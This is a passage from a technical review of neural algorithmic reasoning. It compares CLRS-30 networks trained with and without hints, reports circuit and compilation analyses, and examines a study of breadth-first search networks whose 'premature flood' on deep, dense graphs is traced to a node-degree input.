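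The usual architecture also lets a network bypass the hints. The processor passes both its full vectors and the predicted hints to the next step, and the output decoder reads the vectors. A network can therefore compute the answer in one part of its vectors and the hints in another. The loss rewards correct hints and correct outputs, but it doesn't require the outputs to depend on the hints.

Someone also has to choose the hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova point out that each hint should be computable from the previous one in a single round of message passing, so hints that suit one architecture may not suit another.

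### Scores with and without hints

Mahdavi and colleagues compared the published CLRS-30 scores of three processors trained with hints to the scores of the same processors, which they trained without hints. The message-passing processor connects all pairs of nodes, the pointer graph network passes messages only along edges from the input or the hints, and the graph attention network weights its messages by attention. The last column of the table leaves out the four sorting tasks and averages the other 26.

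| Processor | Hints | Validation (16 nodes) | Test (64 nodes) | Test without sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | Yes | 96.63% | 51.02% | 57.05% |
| Message passing | No | 93.83% | 60.04% | 61.18% |
| Pointer graph network | Yes | 89.47% | 52.31% | 57.98% |
| Pointer graph network | No | 83.79% | 57.02% | 56.47% |
| Graph attention | Yes | 95.66% | 44.69% | 49.36% |
| Graph attention | No | 78.83% | 49.53% | 48.80% |

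All three processors did better on the larger test inputs without hints, although hints helped all three in validation. If hints taught a step rule that carries over to larger inputs, one would expect them to help on the test inputs too.

However, much of the difference comes from sorting. Removing hints raised the message-passing processor's score from 5.27% to 50.13% on bubble sort and from 10.94% to 63.72% on heapsort. The benchmark includes four sorting algorithms, but without hints these tasks differ only in the number of steps, so it effectively counts sorting four times. On the other 26 tasks, two of the three processors did slightly better with hints. The message-passing processor still did better without them, by 4 points, but nearly 60% of that difference comes from one task, Jarvis' march, where removing hints raised its score from 34.86% to 95.46%.

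Removing the hints can also change the network itself. On tasks without an input graph, the pointer graph network gets all its edges from the hints, so its nodes cannot exchange messages when the hints are removed. This probably explains some of its largest drops in score, such as the one from 65.23% to 15.45% on the maximum-subarray task.

Mahdavi and colleagues tried several ways of making hints useful, mostly on depth-first search. Accuracy rose as they used fewer hints, but never exceeded the accuracy without hints. Training each step separately, on the assumption that it depends only on the previous state, did not help either.

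Saldyt and Kambhampati also compared training with and without hints, using graph attention networks and at least 128 runs for each baseline. Without hints, the average score rose from 94.82% to 98.74% on breadth-first search, from 86.59% to 90.14% on Bellman–Ford, and from 11.82% to 16.49% on depth-first search. The averages with hints for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford are somewhat low because they include runs with additional regularization. Hints made little difference to the best runs, which scored 92.24% and 91.80% on Bellman–Ford, for example.

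The difference is smaller with the newer processor designed by Ibarz and colleagues. In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's comparison, scores were higher without hints on 12 of 18 tasks, and the average was 80.5% without hints and 76.8% with them. Heapsort alone accounts for more than half of that difference.

The same comparison includes Hint-ReLIC, which uses hints differently. It changes parts of the input that don't affect the algorithm's next step and trains the network to make the same prediction. It scored higher than ordinary hint training on 15 of the 17 tasks with results for both, including 95.16% against 32.12% on heapsort. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) reports further gains from hiding some hints and training the encoder to reconstruct them. *KNARsack* (2025) finds that supervising intermediate states for the knapsack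 problem improves generalization, but describes it as insufficient without changes to the architecture. These results suggest that intermediate states can be useful even though ordinary hint training performs poorly.

None of these scores shows whether a network followed the algorithm. A network may have learned the same steps without hints, or may have been trained with hints but computed its answers without using them. Researchers have to examine the intermediate states to find out.

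### Sorted lists long before the algorithm finishes

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared two networks trained on insertion sort, one with hints and one without. After every processor step, they decoded the pointers for lists of 64 elements and measured how many already matched the network's final output. The network without hints settled almost all its pointers in the first few steps, while the outputs of the network with hints changed more gradually, in a partly sequential order.

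The network with hints has two decoders, one for the hints and one for the output. In insertion sort, the hint pointers should become the output pointers as the list is sorted. But this network had not learned that connection, and its hint pointers poorly predicted its final output. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that a network may treat predicting the hints as a separate task.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos found a wider gap between how well a model learns the output and how well it learns the hints. They trained the official CLRS-30 baseline on insertion sort and recorded the output and hint losses separately. Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell quickly, while the hint loss fluctuated and barely declined. The accuracy of a representative hint stayed low at all 15 predicted steps of a 16-element run.

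This is the network from the opening section. Its output decoder could read a sorted list from the vectors for 5 of the 64 lists at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10. The reference algorithm finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. Luck cannot explain the early results, since 16 elements have about 21 trillion possible orders. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output behavior" because the network seems to prepare its final answer as early as possible.

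There is strong evidence that this network did not follow the insertion-sort trajectory, but it is less clear how far the result applies to other networks. The test used only lists of the training length, so it doesn't show what the network does on longer lists. The loss curves cover 1,000 training steps, whereas Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained for up to 10,000. Their network with hints kept some of the algorithm's sequential order, so longer training might make a network follow its hints more closely. The different processor or the longer lists might also explain the difference. Repeating the early-decoding test throughout a full training run would help settle this.

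### When an early answer is legitimate

A network can sort a list correctly in far fewer steps than insertion sort takes. In a processor that connects all elements, element $i$ can receive the values $x_j$ of all the others in a single step and keep the largest one below its own:

$$m_i = \max_{j:\,x_j < x_i} x_j.$$

This is the value of its predecessor in the sorted list, and the decoder only has to point to the element with that value. The method works for lists of any length without repeated values. A network that used it would sort correctly without following insertion sort.

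*Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* (2023) argues that neural algorithmic reasoners are parallel processors, so teaching them sequential algorithms wastes much of their computation. In insertion sort, each step moves one element, but the processor recomputes the vectors of all of them. In the paper's experiments, networks trained much faster on parallel algorithms for searching, sorting and finding strongly connected components than on sequential ones. On this view, insertion-sort hints train the network to sort more slowly than it needs to, so it is reasonable that a trained network would ignore them.

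The early results may even come from the decoder alone. Saldyt and Kambhampati note that a "surprising amount of computation is happening in the decoding layers". The decoder of these networks takes the vectors of two nodes, transforms each, keeps the larger value in every coordinate and combines the results into a score. With suitable weights, it can give the pair of elements $i$ and $j$ the score

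$$x_j - K\max(x_i - \varepsilon,\; x_j).$$

With $K = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, if all values lie between 0 and 1 and no two are within 0.0001 of each other, every element except the smallest gives its highest score to its predecessor. The smallest gives its highest score to itself. Values larger than $x_i$ get a heavy penalty, and among the smaller values the largest scores highest. The processor only has to preserve the original values.

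The scores of the pointer graph network suggest that something like this is possible in practice. Without hints, the network has no edges on the sorting tasks, so the elements cannot exchange messages and only the decoder can compare them. It still scored between 54.56% and 68.77% on lists of 64 elements. If the decoder also did most of the sorting in the network of Mylonas and Spyropoulos, then the early results only show that the vectors contained the values in a form the decoder could use. The increase from 5 sorted lists to 52 might reflect the vectors gradually reaching the form that the decoder uses at the end.

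A control experiment could check this by training the same decoder on the encoded inputs without any processor steps and measuring how many lists it sorts. Testing whether the network has learned a shortcut would require 16-element lists that the generator rarely produces, such as lists whose values all lie very close together. The one-step method above handles these lists, while the decoder's formula fails once the gaps between values are smaller than $\varepsilon$.

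Graph tasks can be easier to judge, because the architecture may limit how quickly information travels. In the reachability experiment of *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, a mask lets each node read only from its neighbors, so one step moves information along one edge. A network cannot compute the answer for two nodes twelve edges apart in one step, so its accuracy after that step should be about 50%. Networks trained only on the answer after the last step scored 50.0% at that point. Networks also trained to give the final answer after every step scored 65.4%, and those with only a small weight on the earlier answers scored 69.4%. The networks that scored above 50% must have relied on other features, possibly the density of the graph or the degree of the source node.

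Learning to make these guesses seems to have interfered with learning the real computation. Given enough steps, the networks trained on the answer only at the last step solved 84% of queries over ten edges, while those trained on it at every step were at chance. The extra targets were copies of the final answer, which can't be computed in the early steps, so training on them rewards guessing. A hint for breadth-first search is instead the set of nodes reached so far, which a network can compute at each step. The experiment is therefore evidence against supervising every step with the final answer, but it didn't test real hints.

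### Compiling the algorithm into the weights

A network known to follow an algorithm exactly helps in judging how closely other networks follow it. Saldyt and Kambhampati built such networks by neural compilation, which sets the weights directly from a description of the algorithm instead of training them. They compiled breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford into small graph attention networks with about 500 parameters.

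In the compiled Bellman–Ford network, each node has a vector of four numbers: its distance from the source, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its own number. At each step, the attention weights select the already reached neighbor whose distance plus the length of the connecting edge is smallest, and the node copies the result into its vector. A node with nothing to update attends to itself and stays the same. Breadth-first search works similarly, except that the network ignores distances and picks the lowest-numbered neighbor already reached. On the five-node graph used earlier, node 4 would attend to node 2 when the search arrives, since nodes 2 and 3 have both been reached.

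To compare ordinary trained networks with the algorithm, Saldyt and Kambhampati then measured how accurately the networks predicted the hints and how closely their attention matched that of the compiled networks. The hint predictions were good only early in a run. The attention barely resembled the compiled version even then, and it diverged further afterwards. Even breadth-first search networks with nearly perfect outputs soon stopped predicting the hints correctly. Across training runs, they found no strong relationship between a network's output accuracy and its faithfulness to the algorithm by these measures.

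The compiled networks also prove that the architecture can represent the algorithm, so trained networks lack it because of their training. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks with the same four-number vectors from 1,024 random starting points. Even with the added components that make compilation easier, the best Bellman–Ford network reached 88.77% and the average was 74.38%. The best breadth-first networks reached more than 99%, but none was perfect.

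Training can even move a network away from the exact solution. When the researchers continued to train the compiled networks, average accuracy fell to about 81% for one algorithm and 82% for the other. The results varied widely with the order of the training examples, and one run kept its perfect score. The BERT model whose weights Zhang and colleagues set by hand to solve logic problems was similarly unstable. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that these solutions are fragile because they store each important quantity in a single number, whereas trained networks usually spread information across many.

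A mismatch with the compiled network is weak evidence of a different algorithm, because many sets of weights can carry out the same steps. For example, a breadth-first network could track when the search reaches each node and leave the choice of predecessor to the decoder. The compiled network chooses the predecessor inside the processor, so the two networks' attention would look nothing alike, yet they would reach the same nodes in the same order. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that their breadth-first networks may track the reached nodes internally but fail to decode this information into hints. A close match would be more informative than a mismatch, but only for the inputs on which someone checks it.

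The compiled network for breadth-first search uses an additional table of attention weights with one entry for every pair of nodes. Because the table fits only one graph size, this network cannot serve as a standard for behavior on larger graphs.

Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that training favors algorithms with many operations that can run in parallel, such as breadth-first search. Depth-first search appears to be inherently sequential. To rule out hint length as an explanation, they rewrote the breadth-first hints to add one neighbor at a time. Networks trained on this longer sequence still averaged 92.90%, compared with only 11.66% when the depth-first hints were reduced to the same kinds of information. These results support their hypothesis and suggest that simpler or shorter hints will not be enough to teach a network depth-first search.

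### Searching a trained network for its circuit

*MINAR* starts from the trained network instead and looks for its circuit, the small set of connections that carries out the computation. The method runs the network on a normal graph and on a corrupted copy with the same nodes and edges but altered features. For a connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, let $z_i$ and $z_i'$ be the outputs of neuron $i$ on the two graphs. The connection gets a score based on

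$$(z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j},$$

where $\psi_j$ is neuron $j$ and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the network's answers on the two graphs differ. The score estimates how much the answer would change if this connection carried the corrupted value. *MINAR* averages the scores over nodes and graphs, then builds the circuit from complete paths between input and output that contain the highest-scoring connections.

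Researchers can test whether the circuit is sufficient by checking that it still performs the task after everything else is removed, and whether it is necessary by checking that the rest of the network fails without it.

The first network learned two steps of Bellman–Ford. It was trained on a few graphs of at most 6 nodes, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero, and tested on graphs of up to 200 nodes. *MINAR* found a circuit of 10 connections among the network's 18,240, matching the smallest one that theory predicts for this algorithm. The circuit alone had an error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Without the circuit, the network's error rose above 21,000.

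This is much stronger evidence of faithful execution than a high test score, because one can read the update rule from the ten connections. The network also learned the algorithm from final distances, without hints. But its design already matched Bellman–Ford closely, since each layer takes a minimum over neighbors. It also ran for only two steps. The result doesn't show what a larger network would learn over dozens of steps.

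The circuit analysis also explains the reachability network that scored 100% in its test by using distances. Its circuit has 11 of 18,432 connections and computes

$$\text{reachability score} = 2.6463 - 0.2927\,z,$$

where $z$ is the network's internal value for the distance. The score becomes negative when $z$ exceeds about 9.04. Knowing this threshold, one can place a reachable node beyond it to expose the error, without having to search for such a graph at random.

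The circuit alone got 98.31% of the reachability answers right. Without it, accuracy was 81.98%, the same as if the network had called every node reachable, so none of the computation was left. Interpreting a deletion test requires knowing the accuracy of a constant answer.

The paper also studied a larger network, with 99,712 processor connections, that learned seven graph tasks together and was harder to interpret. Its circuits for articulation points, bridges and depth-first search overlapped considerably, as did those for Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and Bellman–Ford. The connections shared by the first three tasks can hardly perform a complete depth-first search, the textbook method for finding bridges, because the network scored only 70.73% on depth-first search in validation and 36.42% in the test, compared with 88.22% on bridges and 97.42% on articulation points in the same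 test. They may compute something simpler that is useful for all three tasks, but the overlap alone is not enough to identify it.

These circuits also come from graphs like the validation graphs, and the tests measure how well a circuit reproduces the network's own answers. A circuit for bridges could pass both tests with only a rule for finding chains, because those graphs would rarely include any other kind of bridge.

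## A model that fits every training step and still fails on deep graphs

The insertion-sort baseline of Mylonas and Spyropoulos barely learned its hints. In an October 2026 study, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi describe six breadth-first search networks that reproduced every training hint. On some larger graphs, these networks still marked nodes as reached long before the search could have arrived. The researchers trace this failure to an input that breadth-first search doesn't need.

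### The network and its test graphs

The task comes from *SALSA-CLRS*, which provides small random graphs for training and sparse graphs of up to 1,600 nodes for testing. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained on 6,000 Erdős–Rényi graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. These graphs are shallow, with no node more than five edges from the source in 99% of them and no node more than eight edges away in the rest. The search reaches only 156 of the training set's 61,200 nodes later than step five.

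From one step to the next, the network carries a hidden vector for each node and a mask recording which nodes it has marked as reached. At every step, a node combines its own vector with the average of its neighbors' vectors and also reads whether any neighbor is in the mask. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard component that learns how much of an old state to keep, then updates the vector. A linear readout turns the new vector into a score, and a positive score adds the node to the mask permanently. A fixed rule then points each node to its lowest-numbered neighbor marked exactly one step earlier, so the pointers are correct if the nodes are marked at the right steps.

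Each node also has two input features: a flag for whether it is the source, and its number of neighbors divided by 8. Neighbor counts are a common feature in graph networks, but the benchmark's own models don't have them.

None of the benchmark's test sets is both deep and dense. Its 800-node random graphs have about 15 neighbors per node but are only about four edges deep, while its Delaunay graphs (triangulations of random points) reach a depth of 17 with about six neighbors per node. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore built chains of 16-node cliques, with two random edges connecting each clique to the next. The longest chains have 64 cliques, or 1,024 nodes, and are 77 edges deep on average. For comparison, they also built mazes that are 403 edges deep on average but have only about two neighbors per node.

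Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained 23 networks that differed only in the random seed. All 23 solved the mazes without a mistake. On the chains of 32 and 64 cliques, 17 networks got every pointer right and six failed. The six never marked a node late, but on the longest chains they marked between 22% and 92% of the nodes early. On one chain, the network with seed 13 followed the search exactly until step 16, when it marked the first nodes too soon. By step 17 it had marked all 1,024, a failure they call a premature flood.

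### From the hidden vector to the degree input

The weights don't change during a test, and the mask only records the network's own earlier decisions, so the hidden vector was probably carrying the error from step to step. To check, they set all hidden vectors to zero every four steps and kept the mask. This doesn't harm a correct search, because the mask and the graph completely determine the next step. The reset fixed five of the six failing networks and harmed none of the others. The sixth floods by step five, so the resets have little time to help.

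Depth alone does not cause the flood, since the networks solved the mazes. They also solved chains of 64 cliques with 4 or 8 nodes each, which are 68 and 83 edges deep. Only the chains of 16-node cliques caused floods, which suggested that the degree input was responsible. That input averages 0.62 over the training nodes and is at most 1.38 for 99% of them. Only one training node reaches the maximum of 1.88. In the chains of 16-node cliques, every node is at or above that maximum.

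Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi then overwrote the degree input with 1.0 at every node without changing the weights or graphs. All six networks became exact, as did every other network on all 21 test sets, including the 800-node random graphs, where average node-level accuracy rose from 58.1% to 100%. Fixing the input at 0.5 worked equally well.

Raising the input had the opposite effect. With an input of 1.6 at every node, the network with seed 13 flooded after 48 steps. It flooded after 16 steps at 1.9, after 4 at 2.5 and after 2 at 3.0. At 1.9, all six failing networks flooded even on the mazes, where they had made no mistakes, and marked at least 90% of the nodes early within 150 steps. This shows that the input value is enough to cause the flood, whatever the structure of the graph.

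Networks that passed the original test can also have the defect. The failing networks began to flood at uniform inputs between 1.4 and 2.0. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi probed six of the passing networks, and five also flooded, at inputs between 2.2 and 2.9. The clique chains happen to lie between most of these thresholds, so the count of six failures in 23 depends partly on how dense the test graphs were.

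### Does the network count steps?

A hidden vector could produce a flood after many steps in two ways. It might count steps on every graph, with the readout acting on the count only when the degree input is high. Or it might drift toward "reached" only while the degree input is high.

To tell these apart, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi held the degree input at a typical value, 1.0, for the first $k$ steps and then restored the true value. Let $t^*$ be the step at which the flood normally starts. A network that counts has been counting all along, so it should flood at step $\max(t^*, k+1)$. A network that drifts has lost $k$ steps and should flood at $k+t^*$. If the flood actually starts at step $o$, the score

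$$s = \frac{(k+t^*) - o}{\min(k,\; t^*-1)}$$

is 0 when drift predicts the start correctly and 1 when counting does, because the denominator is the gap between the two predictions. For seed 13 with $k = 32$, drift predicts step 48 and counting predicts step 33. The flood started at step 40, for a score of 8/15, or about 0.53.

The table gives the median start for each failing network with $k = 32$, and its median score over all graphs and values of $k$:

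| Seed | Normal start | Start after 32 typical steps | Drift predicts | Counting predicts | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 35 | 36 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 38 | 42 | 33 | 0.40 |
| 13 | 16 | 40 | 48 | 33 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 24.5 | 53 | 56.5 | 33 | 0.12 |
| 22 | 23 | 50 | 55 | 33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 42 | 70.5 | 74 | 42 | −0.38 |

They had decided in advance to classify scores of at least 0.75 as counting and scores of at most 0.25 as drift. No network met the threshold for counting, three met the threshold for drift, and three fell in between. A second test moved hidden vectors from a run with typical inputs into a fresh run with the true inputs, and it sorted the networks the same way. In the three in-between networks, the vector seems to move under typical inputs too, but more slowly.

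A more direct measurement supports this. At step $t$, a node more than $t$ edges from the source has received no information from any reached node, so its vector changes exactly as it would in a graph without a source. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi supplied the correct mask at every step and recorded the readout's score for such nodes. When the input was high enough to cause a flood, the median score climbed and crossed the threshold for "reached" at about the step where the flood starts. Over steps 2 to 20, it climbed at most a fifth as much with typical inputs as with an input of 1.9. The distant nodes all have similar inputs, so their vectors drift together, which also explains why a flood can cover a whole graph within a step or two.

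The tests don't rule out that some part of the vector counts steps, and they don't identify which part changes. Training a simple decoder to read the step number from the vector didn't help, because a decoder can read it even from an untrained network's vector.

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) describes a different design, in which breadth-first search models can use only $k$ distinct node states and learn without hints. Their behavior was closer to counting. They tended to use the states to number the layers around the source, and their updates were incorrect for nodes more than $k$ edges away.

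### Why the hints could not penalize the drift

After step five, the correct hint for almost every training graph is that all nodes are reached, so a vector that drifts toward "reached" matches the hint. Training would penalize the drift only if the graphs had high-degree nodes that stay unreached for many steps, and 16-node graphs are too small to contain them.

Suppose a node $v$ has $D$ neighbors in a connected graph of $n$ nodes, and the source is not one of them. A shortest path from the source to $v$ passes through nodes that are not neighbors of $v$, then through exactly one neighbor. There are only $n-1-D$ nodes of the first kind, including the source, so

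$$\text{distance from the source to } v \;\le\; n - D.$$

In the clique chains, every node's degree input is at least 15/8. The training generator counts an extra edge from each node to itself, so a training node with an input of 15/8 has 14 real neighbors. In a 16-node graph, that puts it at most two edges from the source. No training hint can therefore require such a node to stay unreached after step two, but the clique chains require this for dozens of steps. Only 0.4% of training nodes have an input of 1.5 or more, and even at 1.5 the limit is five steps.

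The training set therefore does not determine how the hidden vector behaves in the situation that the clique chains create. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi describe this as underspecification with a known mechanism, and as a case of the bad solutions that *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* proved to exist. Here ordinary training produced such a solution in about a quarter of the runs.

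### A second route, without the degree input

If degree fully explained flooding, the benchmark's own models should rarely flood, because they have no degree input, take the largest value over a node's neighbors instead of an average, and don't feed their predictions back in. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained three of them with the benchmark's code and hints: GIN (a graph isomorphism network), PGN (the pointer graph network) and RecGNN (a recurrent graph network). They kept the runs with early and late markings each below 1% on 16-node random graphs. Of these, 3 of 7 GIN runs, 1 of 10 PGN runs and none of the 8 RecGNN runs flooded on the longest clique chains.

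They had predicted that at most one run per model would flood, but three GIN runs did. The floods also looked different. The GIN runs flooded from about steps 18, 39 and 94, and the PGN run from about step 28, whether the graph was a dense clique chain or a sparse maze. The number of steps seems to trigger the flooding, but nobody has examined what these models store in their hidden vectors.

One of these floods occurs on the benchmark's own graphs. The GIN run that floods at step 18 flooded on 199 of 200 Delaunay graphs with 1,600 nodes, where searches last about 23 steps on average. The unmodified models did not flood on the other test sets that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi checked, but most of those searches end before step 18.

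Fixing the flood would not make these models correct on deep graphs, because they also get many pointers wrong. They predict pointers with a separate decoder, and on the longest clique chains the three models averaged between 21% and 48% correct. Always choosing the lowest-numbered neighbor gets 19%. Pointer accuracy was low even in runs that marked every node at the right time, and the reason is unknown.

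Sums cause similar trouble to the degree input, because a sum over neighbors grows with their number even if the network isn't given that number. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the degree input from their own network and replaced its two averages with sums. All 23 runs with averages had been exact on the deep clique chains, but 15 runs with sums failed. When they also cut the gradient between steps, a change discussed below, 10 failed. Of these 25 failing networks, 10 flooded, 14 marked nodes late or never, and one did both.

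A node in the clique chains sums over 15 to 18 neighbors, compared with a median of 5 in training. Scaling both sums down to five neighbors' worth repaired 17 of the 25 networks, so the size of the sums explains only part of the problem. The test for counting also gave a different result here. Of the 11 networks that flooded, four counted, three drifted and four fell in between.

### What removes the flood

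The table compares changes to the original network, which uses the degree input and averaging. The second column shows how many of the 23 runs were exact on the chains of 32 and 64 cliques. The third shows average node-level accuracy on the shallow but dense 800-node random graphs.

| Change | Exact on deep clique chains | 800-node random graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 58.1% |
| Degree input fixed at 1.0 in testing | 23 | 100.0% |
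| Training without the degree input | 23 | 100.0% |
| 200 added chains of 8 cliques | 23 | 100.0% |
| 2,000 added chains of 4 cliques | 23 | 100.0% |
| 2,000 added sparse grids | 22 | 44.1% |
| Gradient cut after every step | 23 | 77.1% |
| Gradient cut after every second step | 16 | 58.7% |
| No hidden vector carried between steps | 23 | 69.0% |
| Progressive loss | 18 | 61.5% |
| Random initial states | 22 | 53.8% |

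The added clique chains supply the missing cases, which are dense nodes that stay unreached for several steps. The chains of four cliques are at most seven edges deep, so they add no depth beyond the original training set, yet they removed every flood. The grids are sparse but up to 26 edges deep, and they reduced the number of runs with floods from six to one but did not help on the dense random graphs. Wider coverage of the degree input cannot fully explain these results, because the added chains contain inputs only up to about 2.25 but also fixed the failures on random graphs with inputs as high as 4.6.

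When the gradient is cut, an error on a hint adjusts only the step at which it occurs, although the hidden vector still passes forward. Without the cut, an error at step ten also adjusts what the network stored in that vector at earlier steps. No run flooded with a cut after every step, but seven failed with a cut after every second step. The protection is limited, since Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi probed three networks trained with the cut and all three flooded once the degree input reached 2.2 to 2.9. When they replaced the GRU with a simpler update that adds each message to the old vector, all 23 runs failed on the deep chains with or without the cut.

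The last two rows are published methods for making recurrent networks run for more steps than they did in training. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) introduced the progressive loss, partly to stop networks from counting steps. The network runs for a random number of steps, then learns to reach the answer using the result as a new starting point. With this loss and an architecture that rereads the problem at every step, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved mazes as large as 201×201.

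The use of random initial states comes from *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022), which argues that a network can make good use of extra steps if it settles into the same final behavior from any starting state. The rule $x \to (x+1)/2$ has this property because it approaches 1 from any starting value, while the result of $x \to x+1$ always depends on where it started. Initializing the state with random noise during training encourages the network to settle in this way.

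Both methods train a network on a wider range of hidden states. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) give a reason this should help. They found that recurrent language models fail on long texts because they enter states that never arose on shorter ones. Starting training sequences from the final state of another text extended some models from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens after only 500 more training steps. They conclude that the starting states must resemble those the model reaches on long inputs. This may be why the progressive loss left five floods among the breadth-first search networks. Its starting states come from the same small training graphs, which have almost no high-degree nodes. Random noise left only one flood but lowered accuracy on the dense random graphs by 4 to 7 points.

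Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tried each published method at a single setting, so better tuning might improve both. The numbers of runs are also small. All six runs in which full training and the cut gradient gave different results favored the cut. If each were equally likely to do better, all six would favor the same one with probability $2 \cdot (1/2)^6 \approx 0.031$, which rises to 0.16 after correction for the study's eight main comparisons. The harm from sums and the cut's advantage on the 800-node random graphs remain statistically significant after this correction. Even no failures in 23 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

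The evidence for the diagnosis is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of training methods, because the resets and the fixed degree input each changed one thing in networks that were already trained. Fixing the degree input repaired all six failing networks and broke none of the other 17. It is uncertain how far the diagnosis extends, since the study covers one algorithm and mainly one kind of network. The diagnosis also doesn't explain the networks with the simpler update. Some of those flood by step two or three, and resets don't help them.

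### A shortcut or a failure to extrapolate?

The flooding networks learned a shortcut by the definition in the opening section, because they fail on deep, dense graphs, which are a recognizable class of inputs. But that definition depends only on the networks' answers. Geirhos and colleagues also define a shortcut feature as one that helps a network on the benchmark but does not work elsewhere.

The networks did not need node degree to solve 16-node graphs, though it could have been such a feature. In graphs that small, a node with many neighbors is always close to the source, so it is reasonable to guess that it will soon be reached. But the networks still solved every 16-node test graph with the degree input fixed at 1.0. The input contributed nothing to their correct answers, and they had not learned to ignore it. The first route therefore looks more like a failure to extrapolate along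 an input that has no bearing on the task.

The second route is harder to classify. A model that floods from step 18 on any graph may be accumulating small errors, like the Bellman–Ford blocks on the road map. It may instead have learned that a search is always over by then, which is true of every training graph. That would be a shortcut in the fuller sense. Resetting the hidden vectors of the flooding GIN runs, or starting the runs from a later step's vectors, could help distinguish the two explanations.

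The maze solvers of Bansal and colleagues and of Anil and colleagues are a clearer example of a wrong rule. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, confirmed that both networks handle much larger mazes than they trained on. In the training mazes, however, the start was always a dead end and there was only one route between any two points. When the start could have several open neighbors, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for one network and 94% for the other, even on 9×9 mazes, the size used in training. Accuracy also fell sharply when the mazes contained loops, and running Bansal and colleagues' network for longer didn't help.

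That network's output matched dead-end filling, a method that blocks off dead ends until only the route remains, on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. Like the deletion rule for bridges, this method leaves every loop in place. Since the network fails on loops even in small mazes, the cause cannot be too few steps or accumulated errors. As with the 200 clique chains, adding a small amount of the missing data helped greatly. Knutson and colleagues found that accuracy on mazes with loops rose dramatically when even a tiny fraction of the training mazes contained them.

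## Designing tests that separate execution from shortcuts

Knutson and colleagues exposed the maze solvers' shortcut by changing one property of small mazes, after tests on much larger mazes had failed to reveal it. Tests of other neural algorithmic reasoners also work best when researchers first identify a specific way the network could get right answers without executing the algorithm, then choose inputs on which that shortcut would give a wrong answer.

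### Changing size and degree separately

Larger graphs in CLRS-30 usually also have higher degrees, so a low test score doesn't show which change caused it. The regular-graph experiments of Mahdavi and colleagues separate the two. Besides the size-only and degree-only tests described earlier, a third test changes both, from 16-node graphs of degree 4 in training to 32-node graphs of degree 8. Each test set has 1,000 graphs. The table gives node-level accuracy, then graph-level accuracy:

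| Task | Only size | Only degree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 81.76% / 3.67% | 98.91% / 81.57% | 74.63% / 0.13% |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 95.33% / 53.20% | 85.72% / 4.47% | 87.02% / 6.67% |
| Strongly connected components | 94.18% / 64.40% | 96.19% / 75.63% | 94.45% / 65.57% |
| Topological sort | 93.76% / 52.02% | 98.56% / 80.97% | 94.30% / 54.12% |

Scores on depth-first search fall mainly with changes in graph size, and those on Prim's algorithm with changes in degree. The last column alone could not have shown this. Prim's score is, oddly, slightly higher when both properties change than when only the degree does, but the two scores come from networks trained on graphs of different sizes. Comparing the first and last columns gives a fairer estimate of the effect of degree, because the training graphs and the test size are the same in both. In that comparison,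 doubling the degree lowers the score by about 8 points for Prim and about 7 for depth-first search.

Even the size-only test changes more than size, because larger graphs of the same degree are also deeper and their evenly spaced positions lie closer together. Holding a property fixed can also remove the cases that matter. For example, a graph whose nodes all have even degree has no bridges. If it had one, deleting it would leave a separate piece with exactly one node of odd degree, which is impossible because the degrees in any graph add up to twice the number of edges, an even number. A network that never reported a bridge would therefore make no mistakes on graphs of degree 4 or 8.

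### Counting whole graphs

If a network gets each node right with probability $a$ and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ nodes right with probability $a^n$. At 99% accuracy per node, it would get about 53% of 64-node graphs completely right ($0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$). To get 90% of them completely right, it would need about 99.84% accuracy per node.

Comparing the share of graphs solved with $a^n$ shows whether errors are concentrated in fewer graphs than they would be if they were independent. When only the size changes, Prim's 95.33% node accuracy would give about 22% of graphs solved if errors were independent, but the network solved 53.20%, with about three wrong nodes in each graph it failed. For strongly connected components with both changes, independent errors would give 16%, but the network solved 65.57%, with about five wrong nodes per failed graph. Such clustering can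 be harmless, since one wrong choice early in an algorithm often spoils several later ones. It can also mean that the failed graphs share a property that a wrong rule mishandles, so they are worth inspecting.

Node-level and graph-level scores can rank networks in opposite orders. On breadth-first search in random graphs of 800 nodes, the pointer graph network in *SALSA-CLRS* got 99.0% of nodes right but only 0.2% of graphs. On similar graphs, the networks with a degree input that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained averaged 65.1% of nodes and 37.8% of graphs. The pointer graph network makes a few mistakes on nearly every graph, while the networks with a degree input tend to solve a graph completely or get many nodes wrong.

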